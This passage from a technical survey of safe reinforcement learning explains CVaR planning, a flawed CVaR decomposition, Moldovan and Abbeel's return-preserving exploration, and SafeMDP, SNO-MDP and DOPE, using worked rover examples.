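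Bäuerle and Ott (2011) solved the original problem by including the accumulated cost in the state. For a fixed ν, the policy affects only one part of the formula, the average amount by which the total cost exceeds ν. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary MDP whose state includes ν minus the accumulated cost, with a penalty at the end of 1/α for each unit of total cost above ν. It solves this MDP for different values of ν and keeps the best result.

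The CVaR planner of Chow and colleagues updates the remaining budget with the same rule as Sootla and colleagues. But it chooses the initial budget itself and penalizes overspending, whereas Sootla and colleagues forbid overspending.

According to Chow and colleagues, Bäuerle and Ott show that the best policy needs only the time, the state and the running cost as inputs, and never has to randomise. This is true when the aim is to minimise CVaR, but randomising can still help when the aim is to keep CVaR within a limit. A CVaR limit of 0.2 over the worst half of runs is the same as a 10% limit on the machine's failure probability, and the best policy under that limit runs fast on the third step with probability 5.5%.

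### Learning under chance and CVaR limits

Solving the enlarged MDP exactly is practical only for small problems. Chow and colleagues therefore search for a good policy by trial and error. For a CVaR limit β on the total cost Z, they use a Lagrangian, which for a reward-maximising agent is

V(π) − λ ( ν + E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] / α − β )

In each round, the algorithm simulates a batch of runs, then adjusts the threshold ν fastest, the policy more slowly, and the Lagrange multiplier λ slowest. The threshold rises if more than a fraction α of the runs cost at least ν and falls if fewer do, so it settles at the VaR. The algorithm provably converges to a locally optimal policy, which means no small change would improve it, though a very different policy might be much better. Another version of the algorithm handles chance constraints. It does not discount the cost, because in engineering a future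 threat often matters as much as a present one.

Only runs whose cost is at least ν contribute to the risk part of the policy update. With α = 0.05 and batches of 100 runs, that is about five runs per update. If a crash happens in 1 in 10,000 runs, most batches contain no crash, so the algorithm gets no information from them about how to avoid one.

Mestres and colleagues give a guarantee that also covers training. If the first policy meets the chance constraint, with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. The margin depends on any bias in the estimates and on the number of runs per update. Their formula requires about 226,000 runs per update to keep the sampling error in the failure probability to 0.01, with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates. Estimating the direction of improvement can take many more runs, because the requirement grows with the number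 of policy parameters.

The guarantee limits each policy's probability of failure, but failures can still occur during training. At a failure probability of 1%, about 2,260 of 226,000 runs would fail. Mestres and colleagues train their policies in a simulator, where such failures do no harm.

### Changing course after good news

CVaR plans are time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent that replans partway through with the same α may abandon a plan that was optimal at the start. Suppose a rover faces a 10% chance of a dust storm that causes 100 units of damage and ends the trip. If there is no storm, it reaches a slope, where it can take a detour that always causes 20 units of damage or drive straight up with a 10% chance of 30 units. The designer wants to minimize the CVaR of damage over the worst 20% of runs.

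| Choice in clear weather | CVaR from the start | CVaR from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 60 | 20 |
| Straight up | 63.5 | 15 |

The detour is better before the trip, but driving straight up looks better once the rover reaches the slope. From the start, storm runs fill half of the worst 20%, so the other half comes from the 90% of runs with clear weather. The original plan is therefore based on the worst 11% of clear runs (10 out of 90). A rover that replans at the slope uses the worst 20% of clear runs, which gives the risk of damage less weight.

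The remedy seems to be to carry a changed value forward, as with the failure limit in Haviv's example. If the rover used a value of 11% at the slope, the CVaR of driving straight up would be 27 and the rover would stick to the detour.

### A decomposition that fails

In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone turned this idea into a planning algorithm that adds the current fraction to the state and works backwards. This approach has two apparent advantages over tracking the running cost. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, and a single computation should give the best policy for every initial α. Many later papers adopted the method, and some applied it to automated driving.

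Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can give the wrong answer, however finely it divides the range of fractions. In their counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a safe action and receive 0, or gamble on a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. In the second, it always receives 10. The aim is to maximise the average reward in the worst half of runs.

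With the safe action, the worst half of runs all receive 0, so their average is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that receive −50 and another 30% that receive 10, so their average is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm calculates 4.

The error arises because the algorithm picks the best action separately for each way of dividing the worst half between the two starting states. For a fixed policy, the CVaR is the lowest value over all these divisions, so the planner should choose an action first and then find the worst division. The safe action is at least as good when at most 60% of the worst half comes from the first state. Above 60%, the gamble is better because the worst half then includes some of its wins. If the action can depend on the division, the worst division is 60%, where both actions give 4. A real agent can't adapt this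 way because it has to choose its action without knowing the division.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the algorithm never underestimates a policy's CVaR of reward, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The calculation is exact for policies that ignore the current fraction. It can overestimate the CVaR when a policy's actions depend on the fraction, and the algorithm was designed to find policies of this kind.

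They also show that no repair can give a single policy that works for every initial α. In a three-action version of the counterexample, the best action in the first state is different for initial fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the agent reaches that state with the same current fraction of 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that sees only the state and the current fraction must take the same action each time, so it chooses the wrong action in at least two of the three cases.

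Hau and colleagues found that a similar decomposition does work for VaR. The correct formula for VaR takes the best division instead of the worst, so the order of the two choices makes no difference. Methods that track the running cost are also unaffected, although they need a separate computation for each α. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk despite the extra computation.

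## Moldovan and Abbeel's exploration that keeps a way back

Limits on failure probability or CVaR do not cover traps that the designer has not listed. Moldovan and Abbeel need no such list because they require that the agent can probably get back to where it started. They compare this to a skier who stays out of a valley that has no lift. A designer can add this requirement to any explorer that relies on exploration bonuses, including R-MAX.

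### When a policy counts as safe

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it has a belief that assigns a probability to each possible model of the environment. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every observation. The belief can link different places and actions, so that measuring a slope from a distance changes the estimated chance of climbing it. Most authors treat each unknown as independent to make the computation easier, but an agent can then learn what an action does only by trying it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider the ability to learn about an action before taking it critical for safety.

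Suppose the agent leaves home under an exploration policy, and after a random number of steps T someone recalls it. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

average over the belief of Pr( the agent reaches home from s_T ) ≥ δ

where s_T is the agent's state at the recall. The number δ is the safety level. Like a failure limit of zero, a level of 1 would be too strict for most physical systems. If the belief is certain that the MDP is ergodic, every policy is safe at every level, so the constraint matters only where there may be traps.

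The probability of getting back accounts for both uncertainty about the environment and chance outcomes within it. Suppose a rover's model gives a 90% probability that the soil is firm and a 10% probability that it is loose. The rover would get home 99% of the time on firm soil and half the time on loose soil. The trip's safety is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, which is below a required level of 0.98.

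The level is also an average over recall times. After each step, the agent is recalled with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.999 it explores for about 1,000 steps on average. If a policy has the agent take no risks for 4,000 steps and then drive into a crater, it is safe at level .98, because the recall comes before the crater in 98.2% of runs. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe the level as the chance of returning whenever the agent stops, which is a stronger guarantee than the formula gives. Their method also works with a fixed recall time.

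### Three simpler definitions that fail

Marking some states and actions as unsafe and forbidding them is not enough, because whether a state or action is safe can depend on what the agent does next and how often. In Moldovan and Abbeel's first counterexample, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at level .8, while the other keeps repeating a different action there and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave.

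A rover that drives laps past a ledge has the same problem. If each lap carries a 10% chance of sliding into a crater, the rover has an 81% chance of getting home after two laps and 73% after three. At level .8, it may drive two laps but not three, although each lap involves the same actions in the same places. This problem doesn't arise if every action has one fixed result, because repeating a safe action then adds no risk. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) make that assumption in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, so they can work with sets of safe states.

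The definition requires a single return policy for all the possible models, because it is not enough for each model to have its own way back. The second counterexample shows why, using a crossroads with two roads out. In one of two equally likely models the first road leads home, and in the other the second road does. Both models have a way home, but the agent does not know which road it is, so it has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly.

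The remaining shortcut is to average the possible models into one and check safety there. This fails because averaging turns one unknown fact into a series of independent chances. Suppose a rover at the bottom of a slope has a 50% chance of being able to climb it. In the mean model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so the rover almost always gets out within ten attempts. But if the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail, so the overall chance of getting out is still 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel's third counterexample has two equally likely models of this kind and a policy that looks safe in the mean model but is unsafe.

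### Why an exact check is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking the definition exactly is NP-hard. They start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

They turn such a list into a problem of getting an agent home. For each clause, the agent has to pass through one of three states, one per statement, and it can leave a state only if the corresponding statement is true. The belief gives every combination of truth values the same probability. A route therefore selects one statement from each clause, and it leads home only if all the selected statements are true. If some combination of truth values satisfies the list, at least one route can succeed. Otherwise, every route contains a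 contradiction and the agent never gets home. A fast method for telling whether the return probability is above zero would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

However, the proof uses a tiny required safety level. With 30 variables and only one satisfying combination, a route that depends on all of them works with probability 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion, far below the .98 a designer might require. One can construct hard cases near .98 by letting the trip end right beside home 98% of the time and at the start of the 3SAT journey otherwise, but the check would then have to detect a difference of about 2 in 100 billion. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast check that is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

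The theorem also concerns one particular trip, because its construction makes it hard to decide whether the agent may leave home. Moldovan and Abbeel state the problem as deciding whether any safe policy exists, but in their construction one always does, since the agent can safely stay where it is.

NP-hardness means that no exact method runs in polynomial time unless P = NP, but an exact method might still take less than exponential time, because some running times fall between polynomial and exponential.

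### A penalty for not knowing

Since the exact constraint is hard to check, Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter one that is easy to check. They go back to the mean model and correct its error. Write p(s′ | s, a) for the average of the unknown transition probability P(s′ | s, a) over the belief, and V(s′) for the chance of getting home from s′, which also depends on the true model. The chance of getting home under the belief is then exactly the chance in the mean model plus, for every action taken on the way, the term

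Σ average of [ ( P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states. This term is zero if the agent knows what the action does. Otherwise it accounts for the link between the result of this action and the agent's later prospects. On the unknown slope, for example, the models in which the rover is still at the bottom after one attempt are the ones in which it will never get out.

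The exact term depends on the policy, which is what makes the problem hard. But V(s′) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, V(s′) is 1 whenever s′ is less likely than average and 0 whenever it is more likely. The term can therefore never be lower than

σ(s, a) = Σ average of min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) )

This correction is zero or negative, and the planner can calculate it from the belief before choosing a policy. It charges only for ignorance. If a rover knows that a move has a 5% chance of failing, σ is zero, because the mean model already includes that 5%. (The Moldovan and Abbeel conference version prints max instead of min in the theorem, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, but its algorithm has min.)

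### Planning the return

The planner first looks for the best return policy. This is an ordinary MDP with the mean transition probabilities, a reward of 1 for reaching home, where the run ends, and the penalty σ for each action on the way. Its optimal value v satisfies v(home) = 1 and, everywhere else,

v(s) = max over actions a of [ σ(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The score v(s) is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from s.

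Suppose the only way home is a single move that the rover believes is possible with probability q = 0.8. If the move is impossible, an attempt leaves the rover where it is. There are two next states, and each contributes to σ:

- Arriving has an average probability of 0.8. If the move is impossible, the true probability is 0, which is 0.8 too low, and this has a 0.2 chance of being the case. The contribution is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.
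- Staying put has an average probability of 0.2. If the move is possible, the true probability is 0, which is 0.2 too low, and this has a 0.8 chance of being the case. The contribution is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16.

The total is −0.32. In general it is −2q(1 − q), or minus twice the variance of the unknown transition probability.

In the mean model the rover can keep trying, so its score satisfies v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6. Without the 0.32 penalty, v would be 1, because in this model a rover that keeps trying eventually succeeds. The true chance of success is 0.8, so the method estimates a 40% chance of getting stuck when the true chance is 20%. A penalty half as large would give exactly 0.8, which agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's remark that the correction was twice as large as necessary in their experiments.

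With several uncertain moves on the way home, the doubled failure chances add up. If each move is possible with probability 99%, independently of the others, the scores are:

| Uncertain moves on the way home | True chance of getting home | Score v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 80% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0% |

A safety level of .98 thus permits a true risk of only about 1% when the whole risk comes from moves of this kind.

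### Planning the trip

The second problem is to find the best exploration policy. The planner uses the mean transition probabilities again and maximises the discounted sum of rewards and exploration bonuses, subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ

The recall comes at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the first part of the sum is the average return score at the recall. The second part penalizes actions on the way out whose results the agent does not know. The planner can find the return policy separately because it affects this problem only through v, and a higher v always makes the limit easier to meet. The remaining problem is a constrained MDP with one limit, which the linear program over occupancy measures solves.

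The optimal policy may choose actions at random, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it sometimes led to random walks that explored inefficiently. Their agent therefore takes the action with the best safety score among those the policy might choose in the current state. This can't break the limit, since the best of several scores is at least as high as their average. The agent then updates its belief and solves both problems again. It stops when no exploration bonus is left.

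### Grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on small maps of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any number of levels but can climb only one at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the neighbouring squares. At the start, it treats every height as equally likely for each unseen square. The exploration bonus for a move is proportional to the number of new squares it would reveal.

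In one map, the safe explorer avoids a move to the south-east until it has seen enough of the map to find a way back. In another, a move to the east would reveal a lot, and the way back depends on one unseen square, which would block it at only one of five possible heights. The move is therefore 80% safe, but the explorer makes it only at safety levels of .6 or lower, as in the calculation above.

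They also generated random maps of 100 to 1,600 squares, in which 20%, 40% or 60% of the squares were walls. The safe explorer tended to uncover more of the map than the same explorer without the constraint, because the unconstrained one kept getting stuck. The comparison used 1,000 maps per setting at the smallest size but only 20 at the largest.

### The simulated Mars terrain

The larger test used real height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, which Moldovan and Abbeel divided into 5,000 squares. Orbital images gave the simulated rover a rough map, with an error of about 25 cm in each height. From the ground, the rover could measure heights to about 2 cm at 20 metres. The exploration bonus was higher for places where the rover could see a lot of uncertain terrain at close range.

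Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score is the reduction in entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty about the heights the rover removed:

| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level .98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| Safety level .90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| Safety level .70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

Even at the strictest of these levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained rover, because the unconstrained one soon got stuck in a crater. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the heights had normal distributions, which never completely rule out a steep slope.

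Applying the limit of .98 to the mean model, without the penalty σ, did as badly as having no constraint. As in the calculation for a single move, the mean model predicts that a rover that keeps trying will eventually get home if every move on some route there has any chance of being possible, so the constraint forbids very little. Adding the penalty made the constraint useful but roughly doubled the planning time at level .98, from 2.55 seconds per step.

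Moldovan and Abbeel give one map and one figure for each safety level, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The best result came at the lowest of the three levels, which on other terrain could easily have left the rover stuck in a crater early on. They measured what the rover learned, but not how often it could still have driven back to its landing site. The experiment therefore shows that caution helps exploration, but not whether the rover met the safety level it was set.

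### Dependence on the belief

The guarantee is about the agent's belief, so it holds in the real world only if that belief is right. If the rover believes a move home is possible with probability 99%, the method gives the move a score of .98, even if such moves are really possible only 90% of the time. The method doubles the believed chance of failure, which leaves a margin only for errors of up to about a factor of two.

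A belief can also leave out a danger. The Mars model uses slope alone to determine whether a move is possible, so a rover that relies on it has no reason to avoid soft sand. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, make the same criticism more generally, objecting that the agent has to know beforehand how the visible features of a place determine what its actions will do there. Their own method learns this for actions known to be safe and applies the result to similar actions, but it needs the similarities as input. They argue that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, because without it nothing can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

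The average chance of return can also be high even if the agent has no way back in one of the possible models. A level of .98 allows a 2% chance that the whole planet is covered in soil from which no rover can return. If a space agency sends 100 rovers there, it will probably lose none of them, but it has a 2% chance of losing them all. Moldovan's thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that average reward over many runs is the wrong objective when the task can be attempted only once.

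### Excessive caution

The penalty σ applies even when a failed attempt would do no harm. Suppose the rover is at home and has a 90% chance of being able to climb a nearby bump. The true risk is zero, because the rover stays at home if it fails and can certainly come back if it succeeds. But the penalty for one attempt is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, nine times the entire allowance of 0.02 at level .98, so the planner rules out the attempt. The bound is based on the worst case for the next states, even when they are equally safe. This mattered less in the experiments because the agent could see or measure the neighbouring heights before it moved.

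The method is also cautious because the planner has to fix the return policy without knowing what the agent will learn later. At the crossroads, a rover with a camera might see on arrival which road leads home, but the definition still gives it a 50% chance of getting home. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies a similar problem, in which one strategy has to reach a target in either of two environments without being told which is real. It proves that memory and random choices can raise the chance of success in both. Replanning removes some of this excess caution, because the agent uses what it has learned so far. But it can't help when the first plan rules out a trip that one look on the way would have made safe. For these reasons the method searches only some of the policies that keep a way back, as the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes.

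### Small state spaces

Moldovan and Abbeel describe their method as almost as fast as planning in a known MDP, while Turchetta and colleagues consider it computationally demanding even for small state spaces. Both descriptions are fair, because a single plan at level .98 took only 3.6 times as long as an unconstrained one, but every observation changes the belief, so the planner has to plan again from scratch at every step. At 5.86 seconds each, 15,000 steps take about 24 hours.

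Six seconds of planning is negligible for a rover that takes a quarter of an hour to cross one square, but too long for a helicopter. A helicopter's position, speed and angles also vary continuously, and dividing them into a grid would produce far more than 5,000 states. In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel estimated that an efficient implementation of an earlier version of their method could handle 10,000 states or more, which would still be too few for a helicopter.

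### Return is only part of safety

A robot that knocks someone over and then drives home counts as safe under the definition, because it was still able to return. The return may also take any length of time, even longer than the battery lasts. For such cases, Moldovan and Abbeel let the designer add constraints, each with its own level. These can require a return within a fixed number of steps, a minimum expected reward, or a low probability of leaving a set of approved states and actions. Their workshop paper illustrates the minimum reward with a chemical plant that must still cover its costs during experiments with its settings.

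Adding a separate limit on danger means someone again has to list at least some of the dangers. Roderick and colleagues accept this and tell the agent which actions are immediately dangerous. They require a route home that never uses any of those actions. The agent still has to discover which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where only dangerous ones are left. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also requires a route back through safe states, and the route must still work after a random slip.

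The definition can also be too strict. If the most valuable samples are at the bottom of a crater, a rover at the end of its working life should probably drive in and stay there. The 2011 paper assumes that the agent can reach its objective and return, which rules out one-way missions.

### What the safety level means over many steps

The algorithm replans after every step, each time setting home to the agent's current state. The first plan preserves a way back to the landing site, the second a way back to the next square, and so on. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, summarise the approach as taking only actions that probably allow a return to the current state.

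At a safety level of 1, moving the home state doesn't stop the agent from returning to where it started. If the agent is certain to be able to undo each move, it can undo the whole journey one move at a time. The 2011 grid experiments used this level, and Moldovan and Abbeel rightly concluded that the agent would always stay in the region it started in. Below 1 the argument fails, because the chance of undoing the whole journey this way is the product of the chances of undoing each move.

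Suppose a rover is driving along a valley, and each new square has an independent 1% chance of being impossible to drive back across, which the rover can discover only by trying. The return score for one such square is .98, so the first step just meets a limit of .98. Home then moves to the first square, so the second step also scores .98 and is allowed. If home had stayed at the landing site, the second step would have scored .96 and been rejected. After 69 squares, the rover has only a 50% chance of being able to return to its landing site, although every step met the limit.

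Fixing home at the landing site would solve this problem, but each new plan would still get a fresh limit. The risk of sliding into a crater could therefore build up across plans, as the risk of a breakdown did for the machine. Moving home makes this worse, because if the rover slides into a crater, the crater floor becomes its new home and it continues as before.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A detour takes 20 steps and is perfectly safe. Each trip through the crowd would pass a safety test at level .98 and earns about 89 points on average, compared with 80 for the detour. But the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 such trips, and over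 23 or more trips the detour has the higher expected total.

Roderick and colleagues give the same warning about any agent that is merely safe with high probability at every step. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee doesn't limit the total risk, but in practice their rover takes far less than a 2% risk per step. It has only 5,000 squares to visit, measures most slopes before driving on them, and stops when there is nothing left to learn.

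Replanning from the current state does prevent some disasters that a single plan allows. As in the lottery example, a single plan can allow certain disaster in a rare situation, but an agent that replans when it reaches that situation gets a new limit, which forbids the disaster. Replanning at every step also avoids the policy that drives into a crater after 4,000 steps, because the agent carries out only the first step of each plan.

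A designer could make the safety level cover the whole mission by keeping home fixed and adding Wang and Gros's rule that each new plan must be at least as safe as the rest of the old one. If the belief is right, the first plan's 98% would then hold until the recall. But the rover would eventually use up its risk allowance and have to stay on ground it is sure about. Roderick and colleagues instead prove that, with high probability, no action in the entire run is dangerous. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also proves a bound that covers all steps together. Both methods start from a region the designer already knows is safe.

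## Exploring outward from a known-safe region or policy

An agent that starts in a safe region can collect evidence there about the places just outside it. When the evidence is strong enough, the agent can add those places to the safe region, move to the new edge, and repeat. This only works if a measurement in one place carries information about places the agent has not visited.

### Growing a safe set

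SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The agent doesn't know the safety function q(s), which must stay at or above a threshold h in every state it visits. For a rover, q could measure how gentle the slope is. The agent can take noisy measurements of q, but only in states it visits.

The designer models q as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how strongly the values at two places are correlated, so a measurement in one state also changes the estimates for its neighbours. For each state, the model gives a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), and the agent works with the interval

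μ(s) ± √β σ(s)

where β sets the level of caution. Write l(s) for the lower end. The method also assumes that q changes by at most L per unit of distance. A state s then passes the safety test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

For example, if l is 0.3 above the threshold in one square and L is 0.1 per metre, every square within 3 metres passes.

A state that passes can still be a trap, or be reachable only through unsafe states. The agent therefore adds a state to the safe set only if it can step there from the current set and return through states that also pass. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly require a way back, but here each action has one fixed result, so the agent can check this by searching a map.

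The agent next looks for states in the safe set where a favourable measurement would certify a new state as safe. It travels to the one it is most uncertain about by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the model. It stops when its uncertainty about all of them is below a tolerance ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state with q below h. After finitely many measurements, its safe set also includes every state that any method could certify from the same start with measurements accurate to ε. The number of measurements required grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε², and is larger if q can change quickly from place to place.

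### The Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data for an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. They divided it into squares of 1 metre, compared with 20 metres in Moldovan and Abbeel's test. The area contains a hill that the rover cannot climb and a crater that it cannot leave. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe action:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
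| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe action |
| Without the return requirement | Soon got stuck in a place with no safe way on |
| Without the safety requirement | Crossed the rim of the crater and took an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Took an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Without the search for informative edges | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

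The second and third rows show that the rover needs both requirements. Without the return requirement, it never attempts a steep climb but can still drive into a dead end. Without the safety requirement, it relies on a map in which every square is reachable, so there always seems to be a way back.

The experiment used a much less cautious interval than the theorem's, so its safe result does not confirm the theorem. The theorem sets β to 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ), where B limits how rough q can be and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about q. For t = 525 and δ = 0.05, each end of the theorem's interval is more than 480 standard deviations from the mean even if γₜ is only 1, so an agent using it would hardly leave its starting area.

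The experiment used β = 2, which is 1.4 standard deviations by the same formula. A normally distributed value falls below the lower end of that interval about 8% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues say they chose this value for safety in each round separately, not over the whole run. They also left a margin by treating slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe, although the rover could climb 30.

### Learning only what the task requires

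SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, even if the agent needs only a small part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) avoids this with an add-on for existing learning algorithms that ignore safety. The algorithm proposes a state to visit. If the add-on has certified that state as safe, the agent goes there. Otherwise, the agent collects evidence only about that state until the add-on can certify it or gives up on it.

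The add-on also expands the safe set faster. In a row of 100 states where the evidence for each state certifies the next as safe, SafeMDP adds one state per round and needs 99 rounds, while the new method needs one.

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, separate learning about safety from earning reward. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does. It then fixes the set and looks for the best policy inside it, adding a bonus where the reward is still uncertain. No uncertainty about safety remains in the second stage, so standard proofs about exploration apply. With high probability, the agent stays safe and eventually earns nearly the best reward available in the region it can safely learn about.

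The first stage can take so long that the agent loses much of the reward it could have earned, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The planner assumes the highest plausible rewards in states that might still turn out to be safe, and the lowest plausible rewards in states it has already certified. If the best plan still stays among the certified states, exploring further can't lead to a better one, and the first stage can end. A more practical version weights the rewards in uncertified states by the probability that those states are safe, which keeps the guarantee on safety but loses the one on reward.

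They compared the methods on a Mars map of 40 by 30 squares with randomly generated rewards:

| Method | Reward, as a share of what an agent with full knowledge earns |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 |
| Earlier reward-seeking method with no guarantee on reward | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action, so the differences come from how much time each spent exploring states it did not need to. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP did worse than a method with no guarantee on reward.

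### Actions with unknown and random results

SafeMDP and SNO-MDP assume that only the safety function and the reward are unknown, and that the outcome of each action is known. They therefore cannot handle a rover that may slide on loose sand when nobody knows in advance how often. Analogous Safe-state Exploration, a method by Roderick and colleagues, learns random transitions from scratch. In their example, a tightrope walker preparing to cross between two skyscrapers practises on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

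The designer supplies the analogies. For a pair of state-action combinations, such as "step forward at the middle of the practice rope" and the same step on the real rope, the designer says which results correspond and gives a distance Δ. The differences between the probabilities of corresponding results must add up to at most Δ. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ can be 0. Suppose each step either succeeds or ends in a slip, and the walker slips on 10% of practice steps. If Δ is 0.04, the chance of slipping on the real rope is at most 12%, because any increase in the chance of slipping lowers the chance of success by the same amount, and both differences count toward Δ.

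Before taking an action that could be fatal, the walker must know that it cannot fall, and safe trials alone cannot prove this. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible result has a probability of at least τ, a known value. If τ is 0.05, the chance of never seeing a given possible result in 100 tries is at most about 0.6%. Once the sampling error and Δ add up to less than τ, the walker can rule out any result it has not seen in its trials.

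The agent plans optimistically towards its goal and checks whether the plan stays within the set it has certified as safe. If not, it practises actions that would help certify that plan. In a simulated world of islands surrounded by dangerous states, the new method entered no unsafe states, while R-MAX entered 5,016 on average, even with the same analogies. However, the designers had supplied correct analogies, and a false one could lead the agent to certify a fatal step.

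### Learning from a known safe policy

Sometimes a designer cannot list safe states but has a policy that works, such as a factory's existing controller. The agent then usually learns in episodes, which are runs of fixed length that each start afresh. In every episode, the expected cost of the agent's policy must stay within the limit d, even though the agent does not yet know the transition probabilities.

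The machine with two speeds shows how this can work. Suppose each episode uses a new machine, the limit on its failure probability is 10%, and the known safe policy is "always slow". At first, the learner has no data on the fast speed, so it has to assume the worst case, in which any fast step breaks the machine. It can still run fast for a single step in 10% of episodes. If five of the first 100 fast steps cause breakdowns, the risk per fast step is below about 10% with 95% confidence, so the learner can take one fast step in nearly every episode.

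*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to any finite constrained MDP. The algorithm adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each action, and the penalty shrinks as the agent gathers data on that action. A policy whose cost stays within the limit after these penalties is, with high probability, safe in the real environment. Since this pessimism about cost discourages the agent from trying anything new, the algorithm is also optimistic about reward. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions and plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.

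In the first episodes, the penalties are so large that not even the safe policy passes the test. The agent therefore follows the safe policy until it has enough data about the states that policy visits. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a safe policy of known cost d₀, this takes about

S²AH⁴ / (d − d₀)²

episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. After K episodes, the regret relative to the best safe policy is at most about SH³√(AK) / (d − d₀), and with high probability no policy the agent used along the way exceeded the limit. This regret bound is smaller by a factor of √S than that of OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that also never exceeds the limit.

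The difference d − d₀ is the safe policy's slack, and halving it quadruples the length of the first phase. In one test, Bura and colleagues used a video-streaming problem with 21 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a cost limit of 5 and a safe policy whose cost is 1. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes before the agent tries anything new. In their simulations, DOPE stayed within the limit, and its regret levelled off sooner than that of OptPess-LP, which kept to the safe policy for long stretches. An algorithm with no pessimism about cost repeatedly broke the limit. The cost in this problem is the use of a fast connection, so the test involves no irreversible harm.

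"No violation" here means that the *expected* cost never exceeds the limit, so machines still break even when there are no violations. To be 95% confident that two fast steps per episode stay within the 10% limit, the learner must show that the risk per step is below 5.13%. If the true risk is 5%, that takes about 74,000 fast steps and breaks about 3,700 machines.

Other algorithms use the slack by choosing at random between two policies. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) analyses one that chooses before each episode between the safe policy and a promising policy that may break the limit. The algorithm meets the limits in every episode, and its regret bound grows in proportion to 1 divided by the slack. For example, suppose the safe policy fails with probability 0.02, the limit is 0.1 and the new policy could be certain to fail. The agent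 can then follow the new policy in about 8% of episodes. The failure probability calculated before the random choice is within the limit, but anyone present in an episode that uses the new policy could face certain failure.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that such results generally assume both a limit on how bad a violation can be in any one step and a safe policy with known slack. Together, these assumptions let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. If a violation could do unlimited damage, no nonzero probability of aggressive exploration would be small enough to be safe.

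### Violations that cancel out on paper

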